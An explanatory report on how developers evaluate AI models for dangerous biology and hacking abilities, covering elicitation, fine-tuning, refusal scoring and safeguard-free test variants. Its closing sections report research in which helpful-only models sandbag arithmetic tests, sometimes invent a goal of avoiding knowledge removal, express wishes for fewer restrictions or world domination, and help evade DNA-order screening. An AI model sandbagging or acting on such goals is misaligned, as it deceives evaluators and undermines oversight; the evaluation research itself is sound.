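# Fine-tuned and safeguard-free models as a test of how thoroughly AI developers evaluate

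## What do developers test before release, and what do fine-tuning and refusals change?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, chiefly in biology and computer hacking. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, which may be far more than an ordinary customer sees. The company uses the results to decide which safeguards the model needs and whether to release it. After release, other people run similar tests. Sometimes they train the model further first, or use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and sometimes they get higher scores than the company did. How much a higher score matters depends on the purpose of the company's original score.

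### From a threat to a release decision

Several developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing their models and choosing safeguards. One detailed example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way by August 2026.

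The process starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm, and how. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI worries about non-state terrorists using known agents. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine could find then does not qualify.

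Nobody can directly test whether a model would enable novices to build a weapon, since that would mean letting them try, so developers use proxies. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply critical information at five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) names some of these tests, including ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a set of virology troubleshooting questions. For its automated tests, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar step at Google DeepMind, which maps each threshold to a concrete score on a suite of tasks.

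OpenAI puts the scores in a Capabilities Report, which its internal Safety Advisory Group reads. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert probing or laboratory studies. OpenAI may release a model rated High only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. In the most recent biology result, from November 2026, OpenAI rated both its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

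The weak step in this reasoning is inferring a real threat from a proxy test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collects some of the evidence. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed a multistage task. Models have improved since then, so the null result may not hold today. But together the findings show how a model can help people write a protocol without helping them complete the lab work, and the High threshold concerns people who actually make something.

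The tests are therefore better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at establishing one. A model that cannot answer questions about failed experiments is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through one, but answering them correctly does not show that a model would be of much practical help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, makes the same point that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. When a developer states that a model is below a threshold, it is claiming to have ruled the capability out. Shah and colleagues call the underlying argument "inability", meaning that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm and so needs no special safeguards against it.

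Sometimes a developer cannot show that a model is below a capability threshold. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the tier above High, in a model it was about to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, placed the model at that level after further evaluations. The company has also treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had reached it, because it could not rule out that they had.

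A higher score from an outside evaluation may cast doubt on a developer's claim that its model falls below a risk threshold. But a few more points on the same biology test change little if the developer has already rated the model High and built the safeguards, unless those points are relevant to the Critical tier.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

A model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing out a model's abilities is called elicitation. Testers can reword the instructions, give the model a search engine or a code interpreter, let it compute for longer, or train it. They can also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it work in steps, use tools and retry after a mistake. CSIS notes that performance varies substantially with the instructions, tools, computing time and scaffold, and with the expertise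 of the person using the model. Its list does not include training.

A model's score can also drop if it refuses to answer or if it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, a model that declines to answer a virology question scores the same as one that does not know the answer.

OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate everything the adversary in the threat model could get out of the model. That means using the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that almost never refuses on the tests. If the company plans to publish the model's parameters, it may also mean fine-tuning the model. Even then, OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Shah and colleagues call it naive to conclude that outsiders cannot misuse a model just because the developer's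 own staff tried and failed, since a determined attacker may put in much more effort.

A lower bound is an awkward foundation for a rule-out claim, which needs an upper one. Suppose a developer has decided that 60% on some test would signal danger, and it measures 40%. Write *s* for the measured score, *T* for the danger mark and *g* for whatever a capable adversary could add by better elicitation. The claim holds only if

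*s* + *g* < *T*

so in this invented case *g* has to be under 20 points. The developer has measured *s* and chosen *T*, but *g* it can only estimate, from past experience or by trying harder itself. Results from outsiders are valuable largely because they can be a direct measurement of *g*, or of part of it.

### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is the only elicitation tool that changes the model itself. A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets in the original training. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights by training the model on much less material.

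The simpler form of fine-tuning uses worked examples. OpenAI's *Model optimization* tells customers that the trainer supplies prompts with correct responses, and the model learns to respond in that way. This suits tasks where someone can write a good answer.

The other form, reinforcement learning, is training by reward. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the model produces several answers to each prompt, a program called a grader scores each one, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write the ideal answer, provided the grader gives good answers high scores. The guide recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples, and the service accepts up to 50,000.

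Training by reward doesn't work on a task the model never completes, because there is nothing to reward, and OpenAI tells customers that they cannot start from a 0% success rate. But a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one correct answer in 100 independent attempts. A test that gives the model a single attempt would usually record a failure on that problem, even though training could build on the rare successes.

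People fine-tune models for two purposes, and either technique can serve both. One is to remove refusals, so that the model answers requests it was already able to answer. The other, called task-specific fine-tuning, is to make the model better at one kind of task, as a hospital might by training a model on graded diagnoses.

A single training run can both remove refusals and add skill, which makes the two effects easy to confuse. Suppose the invented model that scored 40% scores 60% after an outsider fine-tunes it. If all 20 extra points come from questions it used to refuse, the developer could have found them without any task training, by testing a version that does not refuse. If they come from new skill, only someone who did similar training would have seen them. Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that a developer removed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025),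 a report from an industry body of AI developers, warns that filtering dangerous material out of the training data loses its effect if someone later adds the knowledge back.

### Refusals come from two places

A chatbot's refusal may come from the model itself or from the system around it. Model-level safeguards are refusal behavior that the developer has trained into the weights. System-level safeguards are separate from the weights and include filters that block dangerous questions or answers and monitors that flag suspicious users. Shah and colleagues recommend both, so that one can catch what the other misses.

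A customer usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a separate filter, but a tester with special access can. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, received several configurations of the same underlying model before its release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One had OpenAI's biology filters switched off. Another, which the testers call "railfree", had neither the filters nor the refusal training for biology. On a test that requests help with evading the safety screening of DNA orders, the early version with the filters off refused only 2.1% of the time. The versions with full safeguards refused every request, because the filters caught them all. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed that the model itself refused almost none of these requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version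 that refused every request on that test even with the filters off.

Both layers interfere with measuring what the model can do, so testers need a safeguard-free variant or another way to detect capabilities hidden by refusals. They should leave both layers on if they want to know what a customer could extract.

### What outsiders can change

Few outsiders get the access that SecureBio had. What the rest can do depends on how the developer releases the model.

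An outsider with ordinary access, through a chat window or a paid programming interface, can use better prompts, more tools, a better scaffold and more computing power, but can't change the model itself. Both layers of safeguards stay in place, although some developers relax them for vetted customers. For example, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list "cyber-permissive" versions of its Gemini 4 models, which approved customers may use for defensive security work.

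A fine-tuning API is a paid service through which customers train a model whose weights stay on the company's computers. Customers choose the training examples or the grader, so they can change the model's skills and perhaps its refusals. The company still decides which models and methods to offer, and it can monitor how people use the result. OpenAI also screens the training data automatically before training can start.

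OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, the company closed the service to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. The models available for fine-tuning were already old. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only with o4-mini, a model from April 2025 that OpenAI scheduled for retirement in October 2026. Google, by contrast, is expanding access. Google Cloud made fine-tuning on worked examples generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, though by then its newest models were in the Gemini 4 series.

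Open weights remove nearly all of these limits. The developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, as the startup Thinking Machines did in July 2026 with its first model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Anyone can then train the model on any data by any method, for either purpose, and run it without a filter. The developer cannot screen the data, monitor the users or recall the copies. Computing power remains an obstacle, but a smaller one than it was. Thinking Machines also runs Tinker, a service that lets people fine-tune open-weight models without large computing resources of their own, as The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reports.

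How people can access a model therefore affects how much its developer needs to test. OpenAI counts enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights of an existing model as a possible reason to evaluate it again, because the earlier report may no longer apply. Testing with good prompts and no training might be adequate for a model that people can reach only through a chat window. If the same model were free to download, that testing would leave out fine-tuning, which any competent user could do in the first week after release.

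When an outsider reports a higher score, it may come from an ability that the released model already had but that refusals or poor prompting hid, or from one that the outsider's training added. Whether the score reflects on the developer's diligence depends on whether the developer could have run the same test before release, and whether the way it released the model gave it reason to.

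## How do refusals distort a capability score?

When a model refuses some of the questions on a test, the testers can count each refusal as a wrong answer, or they can drop the refused questions and score the rest. These two rules can give very different scores for the same model. A developer needs to know how well the model would have done if it had tried every question, and neither score measures that.

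### The missing term

Let *r* be the share of questions the model refuses and *a* its accuracy on the ones it answers. Let *u* be the accuracy it would have had on the ones it refused. Then

true accuracy = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *u*

Testers can measure *r* and *a* but not *u*, because a refusal gives them no answer to grade. Any scoring rule therefore amounts to a guess about *u*. Counting refusals as wrong assumes that *u* is zero. Dropping the refused questions gives the refusal-corrected score, *a*, which matches the true accuracy only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused.

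Take a test of 200 questions. The model refuses 60 of them and gets 84 of the other 140 right. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 84 out of 200, or 42%. Its refusal-corrected score is 84 out of 140, or 60%. The true figure depends on the 60 missing answers:

| Share of the 60 refused questions the model would get right | True accuracy on all 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 60%, the same as on the answered questions | 60% |
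| 80% | 66% |
| All | 72% |

Suppose the developer has decided that a score of 50% would signal danger. On the same transcripts, the model scores eight points below that threshold under one scoring rule and ten points above it under the other. If the model could correctly answer just 16 of the 60 questions it refused, its true accuracy would be 50%. If each question has four options, blind guessing would get about 15 of them right.

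The highest possible value always exceeds the lowest by *r*, here 30 points. To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer needs the highest value to fall below the danger mark. With 84 of 200 right and a mark of 50%, the refusal rate would have to be under 8%. Refusals alone can therefore account for some of *g*, the points that a capable adversary might add to the developer's score.

Counting refusals as wrong can only understate a model's ability, but the refusal-corrected score can err in either direction. In the example, if the refused questions were harder for the model than the rest and it would get 40% of them right, the corrected score is six points too high. If they were easier and it would get 80% right, the corrected score is six points too low.

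*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals as wrong, just as exams do with blanks, so that a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping difficult questions. The rule is conservative there because a high score makes the model look good. On a test of dangerous abilities, the same rule errs in the company's favor, because a low score lets it release the model with lighter safeguards.

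A weakness of the refusal-corrected score is that it may rest on very few answers. In SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4 had the higher corrected score on a set of questions about high-concern pathogens, but had refused more than 90% of them. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign on its charts. If a model refuses everything, it has no corrected score. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused a task on evading DNA screening outright, but a version without safeguards set a new high score on it.

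### Are the refused questions harder?

Models sometimes decline factual questions because they don't know the answers. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) examines these refusals and includes a way to estimate how accurate the model would have been on the questions it declined. The researchers ran a second pass with a simpler prompt that made the model answer all of those questions. They also checked whether changing the prompt changed the model's accuracy. When the model answered the same question under two of the first-pass prompts, its answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. Agreement with the second-pass prompt was also high.

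Safety refusals are triggered by a question's subject, which is only loosely related to its difficulty. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compares routine research tasks with "Red-Team" tasks written to conceal a hazard. The routine tasks were full of words that a safeguard might flag, such as "pathogen", while the Red-Team tasks avoided the obvious ones. A filter that reacts to vocabulary will block textbook material along with specialist material. If it mostly blocks textbook questions, the refused questions are the easy ones and the refusal-corrected score is too low. The refused questions may well be the hard ones, however, if the filter mostly blocks questions about troubleshooting work on dangerous viruses.

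A second pass is less straightforward for safety refusals, because a model trained to refuse will often refuse again. Testers can roughly estimate *u* by checking how other models, or human experts, did on the same refused questions. This comparison shows whether the questions are hard in general, but not whether this particular model could answer them correctly.

### The same questions in another format

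Another approach is to put the question in a form that the model seldom refuses. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues did this with four leading models of the time in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025). They used WMDP-Chem (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. The models refused almost none of the questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%.

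The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, without answer options, and kept the 39 that an automated safety classifier labeled unsafe. GPT-4o complied with half of these, while the other three models complied with 10–15%.

o1 and GPT-4o showed similar knowledge on multiple-choice questions but behaved very differently on open-ended ones. If a tester had used only the open-ended questions and counted refusals as wrong, o1 could not have scored above about 15%, however much it knew. Scoring only the questions o1 answered would not have been useful either, because it answered only about four to six of the 39 (10–15%).

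Bowen and colleagues also retrained five open-weight Llama models to remove most of their refusals. Refusal rates on the open-ended questions fell from 46–84% to 3–21%. Multiple-choice accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points, so refusals had not been lowering it. Open-ended accuracy showed no clear pattern, falling in three models, staying the same in one and rising from 15% to 23% in another.

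That last result is only weak evidence that the refusals had concealed very little, because the measurement was poor. One of the original models scored 18% while supposedly refusing 84% of the questions, which is impossible if a refusal can't be correct. The researchers attribute such inconsistencies to their automated grader and trust the multiple-choice results more.

A larger comparison, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, November 2026), bears directly on whether refused questions are harder. The researchers removed the answer options from all 3,668 questions in the WMDP set, which covers biology, chemistry and hacking. They put each open-ended question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times, and sorted the questions by how often each model refused. Then they checked how well each model answered the multiple-choice versions.

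The models' accuracy was roughly the same in every group, from the questions they never refused to the ones they usually refused, and the researchers found no statistically significant correlation between refusals and correctness. In the formula, *u* was close to *a*, so a refusal-corrected score is about right.

The researchers also looked inside the models to see why the format matters. With an open-ended question, the probability that the model will begin a refusal rises gradually from layer to layer. With a multiple-choice question, one letter becomes the likely output over a few middle layers, and the probability of a refusal does not build up. When the researchers disabled the parts of Llama that contribute most to the choice of letter, the probability of beginning a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. The same intervention had little effect in Qwen.

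Both models are small by current standards, and on the open-ended questions Llama refused only about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. A frontier model with separate filters may refuse a very different set of questions, so testers shouldn't assume that *u* equals *a* without checking.

Multiple-choice tests also measure something narrower than the ability that worries developers, because recognizing the right answer among four is easier than producing it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, note that multiple-choice results may correlate poorly with open-ended ones. Their example is ProtocolQA, which OpenAI changed to open-ended questions for its o3 model to make the test harder and more realistic. Such a change may also lead to more refusals.

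### Refusals in long tasks

Many newer tests ask a model to work as an agent, planning, running software and correcting its mistakes over many steps. The model can refuse at any step. If the chance of a refusal is 5% at each of 20 steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without a refusal is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Refusals would interrupt the other 64% of runs. Even at 1% per step, they would interrupt about 18% of runs.

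An agent that would complete 80% of its runs without refusals would then appear to complete about 29%, assuming that a refusal ends the run and counts as a failure. This estimate is pessimistic because it treats refusals at different steps as independent. If they cluster in a few alarming tasks, the same average rate per step interrupts fewer runs.

Dropping the interrupted runs tends to inflate the score, because longer runs are more likely to contain a refusal and the shorter runs that remain tend to be easier. Suppose that half the tasks on a test take 5 steps and half take 40, and that without refusals the agent would complete 80% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones, for a true success rate of 55%. With a 5% chance of refusal per step, its measured success rate is 33% if testers count interrupted runs as failures and 73% if they drop them. Dropping the runs therefore replaces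 a 22-point underestimate with an 18-point overestimate.

Testers also need to know whether the model refused a task or the provider's filter blocked it. LatchBio distinguishes the two. In one set-up with GPT-5.5, the agent only had to judge whether each task was acceptable, not carry it out, but 60% of the routine tasks still ended in a refusal, and the filter was responsible for two-thirds of those. A filter can stop a run before the model has done any work, and the result then provides no information about the model's ability.

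A refusal does not always end a run. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes refused, proposed a safer alternative and then supplied much of what the original task required. On one task, every run contained a refusal statement, yet the average score was above zero. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score excludes any run with such a statement, even if the model went on to earn points. This keeps the definition simple but discards evidence of the model's ability.

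### Failures that don't look like refusals

This arithmetic assumes that testers can recognize a refusal. Sometimes the model, or the filter around it, returns an empty answer with no explanation. Sometimes the model does a harmless task in place of the dangerous one. In both cases, a grader looking for the requested result sees a failure and may attribute it to incompetence.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured how often models return empty answers. They tested twelve commercial models, released between March 2023 and August 2026, on chemistry and biology. In one test, an automated adversary pressed each model for dangerous help in a series of five-round conversations. Three Claude models (Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8) returned nothing in 68–79% of turns, with no error message. The rate was 15% for GPT-5.4, 28% for GPT-5.5 and below 3% for the other seven models. The researchers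 infer that filters outside the models dropped the replies before they reached the user.

In another test, the researchers sent each model 200 open-ended technical questions and sorted the replies into explicit refusals, empty replies and answers. A separate AI model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how useful it would be to someone intending harm. The average rating of the answers alone corresponds to a refusal-corrected score. The researchers multiplied this average by the share of questions that got an answer to calculate what they call expected harm, which counts every refusal and empty reply as zero.

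They then calculated expected harm a second way, still counting explicit refusals as zero but giving each empty reply the average rating of that model's actual answers. This estimates what a user might receive without the filter.

| Model | Explicit refusals | Empty replies | Expected harm, empty replies count as zero | Expected harm, empty replies filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5% | 19.5% | 58.3 | 73.0 |
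| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 17.0% | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 3.0% | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.0% | 0% | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |

The models' ranking depends on how empty replies are scored. Opus 4.8 looks less dangerous than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, if an empty reply counts as safe, but more dangerous if the replies the filter blocked resembled the ones that got through. The lower figure describes the service a customer was using, and the higher one is a better guide to what might happen if somebody got around the filter.

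The exact values deserve less weight than the change in order. The rating model scored a sample of 50 answers about 18 points higher, on average, than three human experts did. The researchers also did not retry a question after an empty reply, so an ordinary technical failure would have counted as a filtered answer. Nobody knows whether the missing replies would have been average.

Jin and colleagues handled that last uncertainty in the conversation test by calculating a range. They scored each model's resistance to the adversary, with 100 as the best result, and counted an empty reply as a successful refusal. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 overall, but 69.4 in the 76 conversations with no empty replies. When the researchers gave zero to every conversation that consisted entirely of empty replies, its overall score dropped to 27.1. GPT-5.4's score stayed at 94.4 because it had no such conversations.

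Empty replies may also have affected their knowledge test of 3,773 multiple-choice questions, where an empty reply counted as wrong. Opus 4.8 got 78.4% of the biology questions right, down from 84.7% for the older Opus 4.5, while the chemistry score rose from 71.2% to 78.6%. The newer model may have been worse at biology, but a stricter biology filter would produce the same drop, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

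Harmless substitutions are harder to count than empty replies because they contain text to grade, and that text may be competent. If a tester asks for changes to a hazardous protein and the model returns a good design for a harmless one, the design fails the test, but the transcript contains no refusal unless the model mentions the switch. Jin and colleagues identified refusals by searching the first 500 characters of each reply for a fixed list of phrases. That method would miss an unannounced substitution. It would also classify a reply as a refusal if it opened with an apology and then answered the question in full. Someone has to read at least a sample of the failed transcripts to find out how often either happens.

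### What a report must state

A reader can correct much of the distortion in a question-and-answer test score by knowing the number of questions asked, correct answers, explicit refusals, and replies that were empty or blocked by a filter. In the worked example, the 42% score, the 60% score and the upper limit of 72% can all be calculated from the counts of 200 questions, 84 correct answers and 60 refusals. A reader could not calculate all three from the 60% score alone, or from a general assurance that refusals were rare. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues criticized Anthropic for describing its test models as "low-refusal" without saying how often they refused.

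The report also has to state how refusals were scored in the headline number, and whether the developer set its danger threshold with that scoring in mind. A 50% threshold that assumes the model attempts every question represents a different level of capability from one that counts refusals as wrong answers.

In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the scoring method, the number of runs and the results under alternative conditions. They say developers would ideally test both with and without safeguards. SecureBio already commits to disclosing which configurations of a model it had for each test. Jin and colleagues recommend that testers publish the rate of empty replies separately from explicit refusals.

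For agentic tests, the report should give more detail, including how many runs included a refusal, the step at which each refusal happened, whether the run continued, and if so, whether its score counted. It should also break down the results by task length, since dropping interrupted runs favors short tasks.

A reader can use these figures to work out how far the true score could be from the published one. Narrowing that range requires evidence about *u*, and the most direct evidence comes from giving the same questions to a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

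## Does a version without safeguards show what the model can do?

Developers make versions of a model that don't refuse requests so they can test them, and they sometimes give outside testers access to these versions before a release. How much a tester can learn from one depends on which safeguards the developer removed and what else changed in the process.

### What testers receive

The smallest change a developer can make is to switch off the filters without changing the model. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its filters off in April 2026, so any refusal in the transcripts came from the model's training.

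A developer can also reduce a model's trained refusals without eliminating them, and such versions often have vague labels. Besides Anthropic's "low-refusal" models, Bowen and colleagues mention hacking tests that Meta described as "without guardrails", even though the models tested still refused requests.

A railfree version has neither kind of safeguard. SecureBio uses "helpful-only" to mean the same thing in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but some versions that developers call helpful-only still occasionally refuse requests.

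Developers may remove the safeguards for one field at a time. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested had no biological safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled on a simulated company network (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Testers can't assume that a version prepared for one field would answer freely in the other.

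### Why the developer has to build one

Researchers often call a version without safeguards "pre-mitigation", which suggests an earlier stage of the same model. That description fits filters, since the model exists before anyone adds a filter, but it may not fit trained refusals. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools, reason and decline dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may pursue several of these aims in the same round of training. In that case, no saved copy has the finished skills without the refusals. A copy from early in the round may refuse less, but it is probably also less capable.

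Starting from the base model doesn't solve the problem either. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) taught several base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics transcripts. Some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests.

So the developer has to make a version for the test, either by repeating part of the training without teaching the model to refuse or by training the refusals away afterwards. Bowen and colleagues say that this test version should be about as capable as the safeguarded model, or more so, on uncontroversial subjects where neither refuses. Testers can easily check this by running both versions on harmless chemistry or programming. If the test version does worse there, it has probably lost some of its ability in the dangerous fields too.

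The variant is also a security risk, because anyone who stole it would have the model's abilities without its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues concede that making one outside the usual training process may add to a company's security risks, and they recommend tightly restricting who can use it.

### GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its safeguards

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is a useful case because the testers had several versions of one model at the same time. OpenAI gave them access on October 26, 2026, and they delivered preliminary findings four days later. On November 6 they received updated versions that were candidates for launch. SecureBio submitted its final report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model, and published a summary on December 2.

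The main knowledge test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many of them about troubleshooting experiments. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its filters off scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about the same on a revised edition that makes shortcuts harder. The previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored roughly three points lower on both editions. The new model also did slightly better than its predecessor on questions about high-concern human pathogens, but worse on general molecular biology and on a test of very rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

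The testers used the railfree version for two longer tasks, in which the model works as an agent. In one, called ReproBAIT, the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. The railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the tool. A score above 100% means the rebuilt tool outperformed the published one.

The other task, Advanced Screening Evasion, is about getting past the safety screening of DNA orders. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on it, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Neither version refuses, so refusals can't explain the difference.

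The versions with safeguards behaved very differently on the same task:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Filters | Trained refusals for biology | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production safeguards (three configurations) | On | In place | 100% |
| Filters off, early version | Off | In place | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | Off | In place | 100% |
| Railfree | Off | Removed | 0% |

SecureBio considered the 2.1% its most consequential finding. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of these requests with their filters off, so something in the new model's refusal training had gone wrong. Testers needed the version with refusal training but no filters to find this fault, because the filters hid it in the production versions and OpenAI had built the railfree version not to refuse.

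The early version refused only 2.1% of requests, but it did not help fully with all the others. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio thought this lowered the immediate risk, but that a user could still apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence.

The 69.8% is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. The railfree GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on a screening-evasion task using a method that was already known and that SecureBio thought would be inconvenient for a real attacker. Anthropic has used a related SecureBio test and plans to drop it. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report released with the model, Anthropic doubts that a good score means the DNA would work biologically.

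### Where refusals changed the score

On some tests a railfree version is hardly necessary. With its filters off but its refusal training intact, GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, where it scored 52.0%, and none of the molecular biology questions, where it scored 56.2%. It refused 0.1% of the questions about high-concern pathogens and 4.9% of those on rare specialist knowledge. Eliminating refusals alone could therefore have changed each of these results by at most five points.

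The likely reason is that SecureBio's VCT questions cover methods someone could misuse but leave out overtly hazardous material, so the model has little reason to refuse. The four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on the VCT chart fit the same pattern, all scoring between about 59% and 62%. These scores are corrected for refusals, so they can't show how often each version refused, but they suggest that the choice of safeguards made little difference to accuracy on the questions the model answered.

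Refusals affect results more when a task is an open request for something dangerous. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of runs on an earlier screening-evasion test, and it refused so much of a protein-design exercise that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on screening evasion, while the updated version with its filters off would have scored zero if refusals had been counted as failures.

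Filters can also lower scores on harmless tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blog post, notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line computer work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards interrupting tasks that involved no hacking.

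### Is the variant a faithful stand-in?

All of this assumes that the version without safeguards is otherwise the same model. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, who worked in the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programs, tested that assumption on five existing models. Three were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two, one of them called Jinx, were versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models altered to stop refusing requests.

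Most of the five models complied with almost every request in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused often, and Opus 4.5 did so to some extent. Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx also often expressed regret and disowned their harmful answers when a user questioned them afterward. This could matter in a long task, because an agent that reviews its own work might do the same partway through and leave testers with an unfinished task.

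Removing a model's refusals doesn't guarantee that it will reveal what it knows. The Qwen models have learned to avoid topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. According to one of the researchers, commenting under the post, the ordinary Qwen3.5 refused 21% of questions on such topics and gave the official line on another 72.5%. The altered version refused none but gave the official line on 96.5%, so the share of frank answers did not rise. A biology test could go wrong in the same way if a variant answered every question but had learned to be vague or evasive on the most dangerous ones.

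The researchers also tested for sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. They gave each model simple arithmetic and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal the testers had assigned it. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5. The ordinary model often recognized the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only one reasoned that its goal mattered more than answering correctly. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less. The result shows that a model that never refuses may still underperform on purpose, though the direct effect on a virology score is probably small because few capability evaluations give the model a goal that conflicts with doing well.

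Some of the changes went well beyond refusals. Jinx's answers to eight open-ended questions, none of which contained a harmful request, sometimes recommended crimes and expressed a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of the variants also went along with users who expressed delusions.

To find the cause, Khursheed and colleagues trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Training the models simply not to refuse reproduced many of the same problems. Training on an equal amount of harmless material did not, which suggests that the compliance training was the cause, rather than fine-tuning itself. The researchers then added training that described the model as a coherent character that complies with harmful requests and stands by having done so. This reduced most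 of the problems, but the versions trained on the most material about their character sandbagged significantly more. Occasionally they did so even when given no goal, and invented one in their reasoning, such as avoiding having knowledge removed.

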